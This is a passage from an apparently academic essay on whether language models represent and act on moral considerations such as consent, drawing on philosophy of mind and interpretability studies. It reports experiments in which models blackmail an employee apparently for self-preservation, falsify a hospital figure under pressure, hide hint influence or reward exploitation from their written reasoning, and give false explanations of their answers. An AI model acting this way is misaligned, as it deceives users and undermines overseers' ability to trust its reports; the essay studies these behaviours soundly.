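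On correlational theories, a state represents what it reliably correlates with under the relevant conditions. A model's states correlate with people's consent only through texts, which record what writers noticed and chose to mention. If people seldom wrote about wrongs that went unnoticed, the model's states would correlate more strongly with reported wrongs than with wrongs in general.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea explains representation by combining relations to the world with internal processing that serves a task, and he treats learning as one of the forces that stabilise such arrangements. Training history can help determine what counts as an error, as it does when it gives a part its function, but training in stages makes that history harder to interpret. *Use and usability* (2026) compares the retraining of networks with the reuse of a brain area that may have evolved for faces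 and objects but now recognises written words. When a system puts a representation to a new use, what counts as misrepresenting can change. A state that formed while a model learned to predict stories about betrayal might later be used to predict reviewers' ratings, in which case some of its earlier successes would count as mistakes.

Finally, a model's words might get their meaning from the people whose language it uses. Most people who use the word "quark" could not identify one, yet they refer to quarks because they belong to a community in which the word has that meaning. Harding cites Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models may count as members of such a community. Membership would explain how a model's word "consent" can refer to consent. It explains less well how an inner direction that never appears as a word could do so. A model could also use "consent" correctly in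 its answers while something else determined its decisions.

None of these sources seems enough by itself to support a claim about W. The claim is strongest when they agree, for instance when a state tracks actual refusals across varied texts, leads to the inferences that a wrong should support, and does not depend on what reviewers happened to notice during training.

### From concepts to attitudes

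Even a state that clearly represents consent may not reveal what the network takes to be true. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability should aim to identify attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot or wanting it to be hot. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, "friend", "photograph" and "consent" could all be active whether the network believes the friend consented, believes she refused, or is considering what would follow if she agreed.

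Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which one system would record another's most relevant attitudes as they occur. A log for the hospital photograph might contain a judgment, with a probability, that the friend refused, followed by a judgment that showing the picture would wrong her and a goal of not wronging her. The goal matters because a malicious procedure could compute W just as accurately and act when W was 1.

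Ascribing a state about harm or consent to a network would start from facts about its structure, weights, activations, history and relevant surroundings. Chalmers finds that most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use-based theories help with abstract concepts but often leave several interpretations open. Consent is fairly abstract, which is a reason to want both kinds of evidence for it.

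Current methods usually supply one kind of evidence at a time. Probing relies on information, while causal tracing relies on use. Causal tracing restores parts of a network's normal activity after researchers have corrupted its input. Researchers used it to find where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, then edited the model to place the tower in Rome. The edited model produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, so the edit had not produced a robust belief. The evidence was better for a network that played the board game Othello. Probes read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers changed a black tile to a white one in those activations, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

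Representing consent also requires matching people to what they agreed to. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on probes that identify names and countries and then detect which ones a model has bound together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". A comparable probe for consent would have to distinguish the friend's consent to the beach photograph from her refusal about the hospital one, whereas a detector for the general topic of consent would be active for both.

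A feature can also reflect what the model is doing instead of what the model represents. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. People can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a tendency in the model's behaviour. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model refuses a request need not represent harm, even if most of the refused requests are harmful.

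Chalmers allows for attitudes in a broad sense that does not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. Someone can therefore accept that a model represents W without accepting that it understands what it is to wrong a person. Searle's Chinese room concerns this further question of understanding.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Moral vocabulary makes these ascriptions harder. Calling a remark cruel condemns it and also describes it, roughly as causing suffering that the speaker enjoys or is indifferent to. Philosophers call such terms "thick" and contrast them with "thin" terms such as "wrong", which evaluate but describe very little.

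Suppose a probe learns from examples that people have labelled cruel or not cruel. It could succeed by detecting whether someone is inflicting suffering, or by detecting whether the text expresses disapproval. Researchers can try to separate the two by testing the probe on a fan's delighted account of a villain's tortures, which describes cruelty approvingly, and on an angry complaint about a late train, which describes no cruelty.

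Some philosophers, including McDowell, doubt that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept like "cruel" separate neatly. They argue that someone who did not share or at least imagine the evaluative outlook behind the word could not tell how to apply it to new cases. If so, no list of descriptive features will label every case correctly. That would complicate using Harding's information condition to test whether a state follows the descriptive part, and the use condition to test whether the network treats the state as counting against an act.

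The photograph example avoids this difficulty by defining a wrong as harm without consent and treating consent as a plain fact. In practice, people disagree about whether a "yes" given under pressure, or by someone who misunderstood the question, is consent. Whoever labels the cases has to decide this before anyone can test whether a state represents consent.

### Cases that separate a wrong from its usual companions

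To support a claim that a state represents W, we need cases in which W and the things that normally accompany it do not occur together. For a language model, the most likely alternatives are that the state represents disapproving words, expected objections or the topic of the text. Five invented cases are enough to give each of these a different pattern.

| Case | Wrong? | Disapproving words? | Objection expected? | About privacy? |
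|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host shows the hospital photograph despite the overlooked refusal | yes | no | no | yes |
| A friend happily lets the host show a picture that everyone calls shameful | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A landlord keeps a deposit he owes, in a plainly worded account | yes | no | yes | no |
| A critic calls a chess opening disgraceful | no | yes | no | no |
| A couple agree to share a calendar | no | no | no | yes |

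A state for W should be active only in the first and third cases. A real test would need many versions of each case, none of them used to train the probe.

They should then intervene on the state. Ablating it should make the model's answers about the deposit and the hospital photograph uncertain, but barely change the readings from probes for tone, topic and expected objections. Random changes of the same size provide a baseline, as Harding suggests, because any large enough disturbance will make some answers worse. When the model gives a wrong answer and the state has the wrong value, correcting the state should improve the answer.

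The hardest alternative to rule out is that an inner state represents expected objections. A probe needs correct labels, which Chalmers notes are easy to obtain for a board game and much harder for realistic situations. The labels for W have to come from people, so a state that matches them perfectly might represent what those people would say. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the labelers more time and information than the training reviewers had, and by asking them which facts make each act wrong. They can then change those facts one at a time. If the state follows the facts when the training reviewers would have missed them, it is not a prediction of those reviewers' approval, though it could still be a prediction of what more careful judges would conclude.

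## Whether running the procedure is enough for moral reasoning

Suppose a language model meets every standard so far. It actually works out whether an act would wrong someone (W) and decides as the constraint procedure requires. Some philosophers would still deny that it reasons morally, but they do not all mean the same thing by this.

In the plainest sense, a system carries out moral reasoning if it works out morally relevant considerations and uses them to reach a conclusion. Understanding morality also requires grasping why those considerations matter and what they imply in other cases. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, illustrates the difference with someone who follows a moral rulebook and can recognise reasons, give them weight and act on them without understanding any of it. Moral agency is a further matter, since Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source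 of moral action, roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, so that praise or blame makes sense.

Implementing a value-respecting procedure is, by definition, enough for moral reasoning in the plain sense. Whether it is also enough for understanding or agency depends on older arguments about minds.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back correct answers, so they believe someone in the room speaks Chinese, although he doesn't understand the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program, because a computer has nothing that the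 man in the room lacks.

One of the questions might be whether a host may show his guests a friend's hospital photograph. Searle could work through every step of the constraint procedure on slips of paper and send back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the question was about a photograph.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, sets out a later version of the argument:

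1. A computer program is syntactic, which means that it specifies only how to handle symbols by their form.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, or meaning.
3. Minds have semantics.
4. Therefore implementing a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Chalmers objects that this confuses a program with its implementation. A program is a set of symbols, but a running computer is a physical system in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. If a brain's states have meaning because of their causes and effects, a computer's states could have meaning for the same reason.

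Chalmers thinks that the whole Chinese room would understand Chinese if the slips of paper in it affected each other as the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain do. The ignorance of the man inside doesn't refute this, because he is only one part of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole that supports this reply. If each of Cole's neurons were conscious but understood no English, they would find it implausible that together they produced someone who did.

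A network that meets Harding's three conditions for representing consent does more than handle symbols by their form, so the second premise alone doesn't show that it lacks understanding. Searle could reply that the network's states, like ink on a page, have meaning only for the people who interpret them, whereas minds have intrinsic content. He attributes that content to the causal powers of the brain. The Chinese room example doesn't settle which view is right, since both sides agree that the man understands no Chinese but disagree about whether anything else in the room could understand it.

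### Which computation would be enough

Chalmers also argues directly for computational sufficiency, the thesis that the right computational structure is enough for a mind. Every system has a pattern of interaction among its parts, which he calls its causal topology. Some properties depend on more than this pattern. If we replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same way, it would stop digesting food. He argues that most mental properties depend only on the pattern. A state is a belief mainly because of its causal role, so a system with the same pattern of interaction would have the same beliefs. An automaton with enough components can specify the pattern, so anything that implemented this automaton would have those beliefs too. The exceptions are mental properties that depend on the system's surroundings. For example, no computation can guarantee that a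 system knows a friend refused, because the friend must also have actually refused.

Conscious experience is harder to fit into this argument, because having a feeling isn't obviously the same as playing a causal role. Chalmers argues that replacing a brain's neurons with equivalent silicon chips would not change its experiences. Suppose it did, and that we replaced the neurons a few at a time. At some stage, replacing less than a tenth of the brain would turn, say, an experience of red into one of blue. We could then install the silicon circuit beside the neurons and switch back and forth between them. The person's experience would alternate between red and blue, but because all the parts still interacted as before, the person would never notice or mention it. Chalmers finds this absurd. Someone who thinks people could fail to notice even drastic changes in their own experience can resist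 his conclusion.

Even if he is right, his thesis is only that some computations are enough for a mind. Three switches and a few wires could implement the constraint procedure, and hardly anyone would say that the circuit understood consent. His argument also starts with a system that has a mind and keeps its organisation fixed, so it supports the claim that a faithful copy of a brain would have a mind. A language model is not such a copy, so we would need other grounds for saying that it understands anything.

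Shagrir raises a problem for the thesis itself in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. In principle, someone could combine many devices like his, which compute "and" and "or" at the same time, into a system that implemented two equally complex automata at once. If each automaton were enough for a mind, the system would have two minds. Chalmers accepts this possibility and compares it to a powerful computer running two AI programs. Shagrir thinks it makes the thesis less plausible, partly because the extra mind would be deluded and would have no effect on anything.

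A more practical approach is to ask what someone who understands a moral point can do. Semler uses a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why the host shouldn't show the hospital photograph can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can conclude that showing it would be wrong when told that it would embarrass the friend and that she refused, and they can give those facts as the reason when told only that it would be wrong. They can also draw the right conclusion and find the right reason in similar cases, such as one involving a private letter.

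The constraint procedure can draw the conclusion from the facts, and can do the same in similar cases if something else supplies H and C. It can't explain anything, so implementing it is not enough for understanding in Hills's sense. However, none of the six abilities seems beyond computation, and researchers can test a network for each of them. They would also have to check that the network's explanations have some connection to what caused its answers.

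### Whether morality requires feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an algorithm can't be a moral agent unless it can feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the vulnerable, or insult and betray people, without feeling anything. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

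1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She says values could only be items on a list for such a system, perhaps with numbers for their importance, which is a fair description of a network that decides by a weighted score.

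Semler rejects the third premise, arguing that a being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects them, and that causing it is bad. People also understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had, such as being a refugee, and they know that making an octopus suffer is wrong even though they can't imagine its suffering. Véliz anticipates part of this reply. She thinks we need only some sense of what pain and pleasure are like, and don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Semler answers that ordinary sadness doesn't by itself enable someone to understand depression, so it is unclear how a little firsthand experience could make the difference.

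This counts against the third premise but doesn't refute it. As Semler admits, the people in these examples are all conscious, and we know of nothing that has moral understanding without consciousness. The case against the premise may be stronger for consent than for pain. Reading someone's diary against her wishes can wrong her even if she never finds out and feels nothing as a result, so knowing what hurt feels like seems less important to seeing why it is wrong.

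The fourth premise is also hard to establish from a network's procedures. If Chalmers is right about experience, some computations produce feelings, and we would have to know which. Véliz thinks that whoever says algorithms can feel has to prove it. She also says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. That was true of the chess programs and spam filters she mentions, but language models often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. Someone who shares her view has to explain why this isn't a response to reasons.

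Her other concern is a practical one, that if we blame an algorithm for a harm, the people who built and deployed it may escape blame. Locking a robot in a cell also would not punish something that doesn't value freedom. These are good reasons to be careful about blaming machines, but they don't settle whether a system is an agent, because developers can be responsible for what it does either way.

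Evidence that a neural network implements a value-respecting procedure could support the case that it is a moral agent, if responsibility depends on recognising and responding to moral reasons. On theories that make emotions essential to responsibility, this evidence would not be enough unless the computation also produced emotions.

### Whether a moral judgment must motivate

If someone says that cruelty is wrong but has no reluctance to be cruel, we may doubt that they mean it. Many philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgment must carry some motivation to act on it, even if other motives are stronger. David Hume argued that beliefs can't motivate us to act morally without passions or sentiments. A network that works out W seems to have at most a belief. If all of this is right, the network's output that an act is wrong is not a moral judgment.

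The first step of this argument is open to doubt. Véliz, who accepts Hume's view, describes psychopaths as people who can report what others think is wrong but have no moral convictions themselves. Semler suggests that they might instead understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but lack the motivation to act on them, which would make them bad moral agents rather than not moral agents at all. If so, a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated to act on it.

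The step from Hume's view to the network is also doubtful. Semler points out that modern followers of Hume usually define a desire by its function, combining with beliefs to produce action, rather than by a feeling. In the constraint procedure, the rule that blocks an act when W is 1 performs part of that function. Véliz would call the rule an instruction, because nothing in the network feels moved by a reason. Semler replies that people sometimes do the right thing because it is right, whatever they feel. If motivation depends on function, we can investigate whether a network has it by checking whether W affects its actions or only its statements.

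### When a procedure governs conduct

Language models increasingly take actions, such as sending messages or editing files, as well as answering questions. Suppose the host can either ask a model whether to show the hospital photograph or put it in charge of the television and tell it to entertain the guests. The model might run the constraint procedure when he asks for its opinion but not when it chooses the pictures.

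A procedure governs a system's conduct in a range of situations if the system runs the procedure whenever it acts in those situations and the result affects its choice as the procedure requires. In this example, the model must work out W while choosing pictures, and must not display the photograph if W is 1. This is stricter than requiring the model's words and actions to agree, because a model that gave verdicts by working out W but acted by predicting approval would also meet that requirement whenever the reviewers judged well.

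To test for this, a researcher finds the state for W while the model is giving its verdict. The researcher then gives the model the same facts in the television task and, in both settings, replaces the state with its value from a case where the friend agreed. If the constraint procedure governs the model's conduct, the verdict should change from "don't show it" to "show it", and the model should display the photograph. The reverse replacement should make the model withhold a photograph it would otherwise have displayed.

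| Does the verdict change? | Does the action change? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The same variable affects both |
| yes | no | W affects the verdict but not this action |
| no | yes | W affects the action, but the verdict has another source |
| no | no | The state is not W, or another part of the model makes up for the change |

Huckleberry Finn resembles a model whose action changes while its verdict does not, since he helps Jim but still calls the escape theft.

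If the action doesn't change, the researcher should check whether the model represents the wrong, W, in another way during the task. If it doesn't, it isn't running the procedure in this task. If it does represent W and displays the photograph anyway, the instruction to entertain the guests may have outweighed W. The model would then be weighing W against other considerations instead of ruling out the action because of it.

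### Verdicts and actions in recent studies

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared models' verdicts with their choices in 248 scenarios, most of which tempted them to break a moral norm. In one, Dana has to record the average wait in a hospital's emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3, a small open model, judged that Dana should record the true figure. But when the prompt told the model that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

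The main analysis kept only scenarios in which OLMo-3 gave a stable verdict and broke the norm in a fair share of its runs. In 19% of these, it usually took the forbidden option after judging a different one right. The figure was 10% in versions without the pressure, and 58% when a system prompt ordered the model to take the forbidden option. The difference between 19% and 10% is borderline statistically significant, but a finer measure based on the probability of each option supports it more clearly.

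Some of the gap comes from the design, because the model could reason before giving a verdict but had to act immediately. Reblitz-Richardson then required immediate answers to both questions, across a wider set of 586 scenarios. In this test, pressure widened the gap by only 1.8 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 2.8 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Three other models showed no detectable effect across the whole set. One of them, Tulu 3, started from the same pretrained weights as Meta's model, so the difference must come from their later training.

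OLMo-3 and Llama were both less likely to break the norm when they thought about what was at stake before acting than when they restated the situation at similar length. To find out what this thinking responded to, Reblitz-Richardson wrote a prompt to generate new scenarios and kept 264 in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present. The model could protect that person only by openly breaking the rule. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, broke it in 140 of 258 usable scenarios without reasoning, but in only 65 after reasoning. OLMo-3 also moved towards following the rule, while Llama changed only slightly, mostly towards contacting the person who could approve an exception.

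In at least two of these models, deliberation seems to bring behavior into line with a stated rule, which protects people only if the rule itself does. A model like this might respect consent in an office with a written consent policy and ignore consent elsewhere. All of these models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the leading ones.

Other comparisons also find gaps between models' verdicts and their actions. Reblitz-Richardson cites an experiment by Strakhov and Claude (2025) in which nine models changed 47.6% of 351 paired choices when they went from judging a dilemma to acting in it. Each model answered only once in each role, so random variation accounts for some of the changes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents with conflicting goals or under social pressure. People have such gaps too.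 *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only limited agreement between the values that ten models and 47 people endorsed and the values they expressed in decisions. A gap between verdict and action therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is not a moral agent.

These comparisons also can't reveal which inner variable a model used. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer by comparing how OLMo-3 makes moral judgments with how it decides whether to refuse a request. Using 42 matched sets of requests, the experiment took the moral content encoded in the model's activations for one request and copied increasing amounts of it into those for another. Copying more of this content had a larger effect on the moral judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off once the copy included a single direction related to harm. About three-quarters of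 what drove refusal lay outside the moral content.

If a model's refusals depended on harm but not on consent, it could correctly judge that the host may show an embarrassing photograph that his friend is happy to share, and then refuse to put it on the screen. Llama's refusals, however, drew on broader moral content. Refusing is also only one kind of action. In the scenarios with pressure, OLMo-3's gap was not detectably smaller when the forbidden option harmed someone absent, although the test could have missed a small or moderate difference. Its choices in tasks may therefore depend on a different state from its refusals. Neither study tested this by replacing inner states during a task.

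## Reasoning that a model writes out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this chain of thought. When the host asks about the hospital photograph, a model might write that the picture would embarrass the friend, that she called it private, and that showing it would therefore wrong her. It might then advise him not to show it. The three written statements match the constraint procedure's values for H, C and W. They could be the steps that lead to the verdict, or something else could determine it.

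### The network and the text it reads back

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. It produces each piece in one forward pass, a single run through all the network's layers, and the piece is then added to the input for the next pass. The system that implements a procedure could therefore be the network during one pass, or the network together with the text it writes and reads back.

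On the causal account, a network and the text it writes can together implement a procedure, because a written sentence can be one of the procedure's variables. When Marr's child adds with a pencil, the carried digit is an intermediate result even though it is on paper. Writing also allows longer procedures, because a network has a fixed number of layers but can keep adding sentences.

If W exists only as a sentence in the model's written reasoning, the network doesn't implement the constraint procedure in a single pass. Switching off the written reasoning may then change the model's decisions, as it did when GPT-OSS-20B had to choose whether to break a harmful rule.

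The software that runs a model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can lead to different reasoning on different runs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should therefore study the range of reasoning a model might produce, not a single example. If a model works out in writing whether there is consent in 70 runs out of 100, the claim that the larger system implements the constraint procedure applies to at most those 70.

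In the larger system, the written steps must depend on the relevant facts, such as the friend's refusal, and the verdict must depend on the written steps. The first condition fails if the host's apparent keenness leads the model to write that the friend agreed, and the second fails if the model ignores what it wrote and bases its verdict directly on her messages.

### Changing the written steps

Researchers can read and change a written step without an alignment map. They could replace "she called it private" with "she said he could show it", delete everything after that, and let the model continue. If the model runs the constraint procedure in its text, it should now conclude that nobody would be wronged and tell the host to go ahead.

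But the friend's real messages are still in the input, so the model may correct the error. Unlike an intervention in a causal model, an edit doesn't stop the old value from coming back two sentences later.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried such edits on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They took correct solutions, introduced an error into one step, cut the text off there and made the model continue. It went on to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics (where its normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on general knowledge (74.8%) and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks (57.9%).

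Jia and Mu had used different kinds of error in different tasks, so they also swapped the kinds of error between tasks. Numerical errors led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic, while verbal errors did so in only 6.5% on school mathematics. The difficulty of the task therefore mattered much more than the kind of error. A model seems to depend on its written steps mainly when it can't easily reach the answer without them. The photograph decision takes few steps, so a capable model may not need to write them down.

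Editing a model's written reasoning and changing the network's inner states can give different results. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two on puzzles that required two to six lookups in a list of invented facts. The models wrote down the result of each lookup. For each one, the researchers worked out what the final answer should become if the result were different, as in an interchange intervention.

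The model Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases when the written result was edited, in 76.9% when the words were left alone but the activations at those words were replaced, and in 11.3% when the same activations were put in a random place. For a smaller model, replacing activations worked in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. That is a fair criticism if the claim is about inner states. But if the system that implements the procedure includes the text, the written word is itself the intermediate variable, and editing it is a more direct test than replacing activations. Replacing activations may also understate the dependence, because the layers before the replacement still process the original word.

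Neither experiment involved moral questions. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of moral dilemmas for testing models' reasoning, includes one that did. Experts wrote about 500 words of reasoning for each of the two options in 30 dilemmas. The researchers recorded what three models chose after their own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's. Depending on the model, the choice changed in 80.7 to 92.3% of cases when the expert argued for the other option, and in 1.3 to 9.6% when the expert argued for the option the model had already chosen.

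The verdicts clearly depended on the text. The effect may be so large because both options were defensible and the researchers replaced the whole argument, so little remained to support the model's first choice. But a model that adopted whichever conclusion the text supported would also pass this test. To find out whether consent affects the verdict, researchers would have to change only the statements about consent.

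Macar and colleagues tested the effect of individual sentences of reasoning in a scenario where a model can blackmail an employee over an affair, apparently to protect itself. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence, discarding those in which the idea they had removed came back. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect on whether the model chose it than statements such as "My survival takes precedence." Those statements had almost no effect, so a reader who took the stated motive at face value would have misunderstood the decision.

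The same experiments show why a failed edit can be misleading. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model might have written at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An edit may also fail because the model has a backup for the changed step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step often made no difference, and attributes this to models recovering the answer from other steps, much as the two-licence procedure can fall back on its second licence.

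### Influences that the model leaves out

A verdict can depend on the written steps even if those steps have the wrong causes. Suppose the host says he is sure the guests will love the hospital photograph, and this makes the model treat the friend's permission for the beach photograph as permission for both. It writes "she agreed" and tells him to go ahead. Editing that sentence would change the verdict, but the model wrote it partly because of the host's enthusiasm.

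Researchers have studied such influences by adding hints to questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the right answers, could influence a model without appearing in its explanation (described in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

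Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced its answers. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. These rates are imprecise, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions were about facts, but if hints influenced answers to moral questions in a similar way, a model would resemble the approval predictor while its text discussed only harm and consent.

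A hint may affect a model's answer through the reasoning it writes, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues collected reasoning that a model wrote after reading a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They then gave the same model increasingly long portions of that reasoning without the hint. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as the portion grew. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to stop and reconsider, and no single sentence accounted for the effect.

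In one experiment, a model screened job applications that differed only in names suggesting a gender and an ethnicity. The names affected which points the model raised, and those points affected its decision. For instance, a remark that a candidate was overqualified often led to a rejection. A fair procedure would raise the same points whatever the name, so a procedure can be unfair even if every reason the model writes is relevant to the job. To detect this, researchers have to vary the name and compare what the model writes.

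In the most extreme case, the answer comes first and the model works out the steps from it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), which traces how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute to each word of its output, gives an example. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the tracing indicated that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 and 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. Editing the 0.8 would probably change the final product, so this step could pass an editing test even though the model had derived it from the user's answer. When the task instead required the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the root of 64, whatever answer the user suggested.

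Sometimes the written reasoning doesn't settle the verdict. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a teammate's analysis when correcting the manager would mean losing a pay rise. They cut off the reasoning of one model, Gemma 3 27B, just before it revealed its decision, and asked another model to predict what it would recommend. The second model was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only about 53% of the time when it was deceptive, even though it had about a thousand words to go on.

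Many of these texts listed the advantages and disadvantages of both options without deciding between them. In those cases, the weighing took place within the network's forward passes. A reader could see that the model had considered honesty, but not whether it treated honesty as a constraint or as one factor among several.

Yuan and colleagues also found that models were more likely to recommend honesty after reasoning, but they doubt that the arguments fully explain the increase. Rewording the question, running the model again or adding random noise to its activations also turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse. Deceptive answers seem to be less stable, so almost any disturbance may make honesty more likely. Better behaviour after reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model acted on the reasons it wrote.

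### Scoring moral reasoning

MoReBench is designed mainly to score the reasoning itself. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, to write criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. One expert wrote the criteria for a dilemma and another reviewed them. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, is clear, explains how the considerations bear on each other, gives useful advice and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for an essential point. For the hospital photograph, noticing the friend's later message would presumably earn +3.

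A language model judged which criteria each piece of reasoning met. Across 14 models from 2025, the reasoning before the answer met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying considerations and 47.9% of those about relating them to each other. Overall, this reasoning scored an average of 55.0 out of 100, and the final answers scored 72.3.

A model can get a low score even if it worked out the points that the criteria cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 for its reasoning and 74.3 for its answers, but companies often release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and the summary may have left out points that the model used. In three of the five model families, the smallest model also scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Longer texts also have more chances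 to meet the criteria.

A high score shows that the relevant considerations are in the text, where they could serve as intermediate variables, but not that they affect the verdict. Two groups of experts who argued for opposite conclusions had almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale up to 1. This makes the benchmark fair to people who disagree, but it also means that a model could earn a high score and then choose on other grounds. An approval predictor might also score well, because reviewers like careful discussion of consent. To test whether a high-scoring model uses the considerations it writes down, researchers could remove the sentences that earned points for consent, check that the model doesn't reintroduce the idea, and see whether the verdict changes.

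Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that training teaches models to sound morally mature. They classified more than 600 answers from 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. They placed 86% in the top two stages, which involve reasoning from abstract principles, and give a figure of about 20% for people. Some models combined such reasoning with choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. This mismatch is weak evidence for their suspicion, because Kohlberg's stages describe kinds of reasons, and people can often defend opposite choices with the same kind of reason.

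### Explanations after the fact

A model can also explain an answer it has already given. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced its computation and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

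According to the researchers, the model learned to add through one process and to describe addition through another. Its descriptions imitate those in its training text, where people described the method taught in school. The same could happen with consent. A model might reject the host's plan because it associates the word "hospital" with privacy, but say it did so because the friend had refused, since that is how people justify such a verdict.

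If a model wrote out the carrying before it answered, and its answer depended on the carried 1, the network and its text together would be using the school method, even if each pass still relied on memorised sums. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped to produce it.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared reasoning before a decision with explaining it afterwards, using 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. They sorted the models' reasons into those about consequences and those about duties or rights, then subtracted the share about duties or rights from the share about consequences. The result was 0.052 when models reasoned first and 0.230 when they decided first, so explanations written after the decision appealed more to consequences. Yet models that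 decided first chose to save the larger group less often. Reasons written beforehand were also more closely correlated with the choices, although a correlation can't establish that the reasons caused the choices.

People also often explain their moral judgments after the fact. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that most moral judgments come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them. A defender of language models can say that if this doesn't prevent people from making real moral judgments, it shouldn't count against models either.

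This reply is right that a false explanation doesn't rule out a value-respecting procedure. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add even though it misdescribed how it did so, and Huckleberry Finn responded to the right fact about Jim without being able to name it. A model might likewise work out W within a single pass and then explain its decision inaccurately. But the comparison with people gives us no reason to think it did. If people and models both usually come up with their explanations after making a judgment, those explanations are poor evidence of what determined it.

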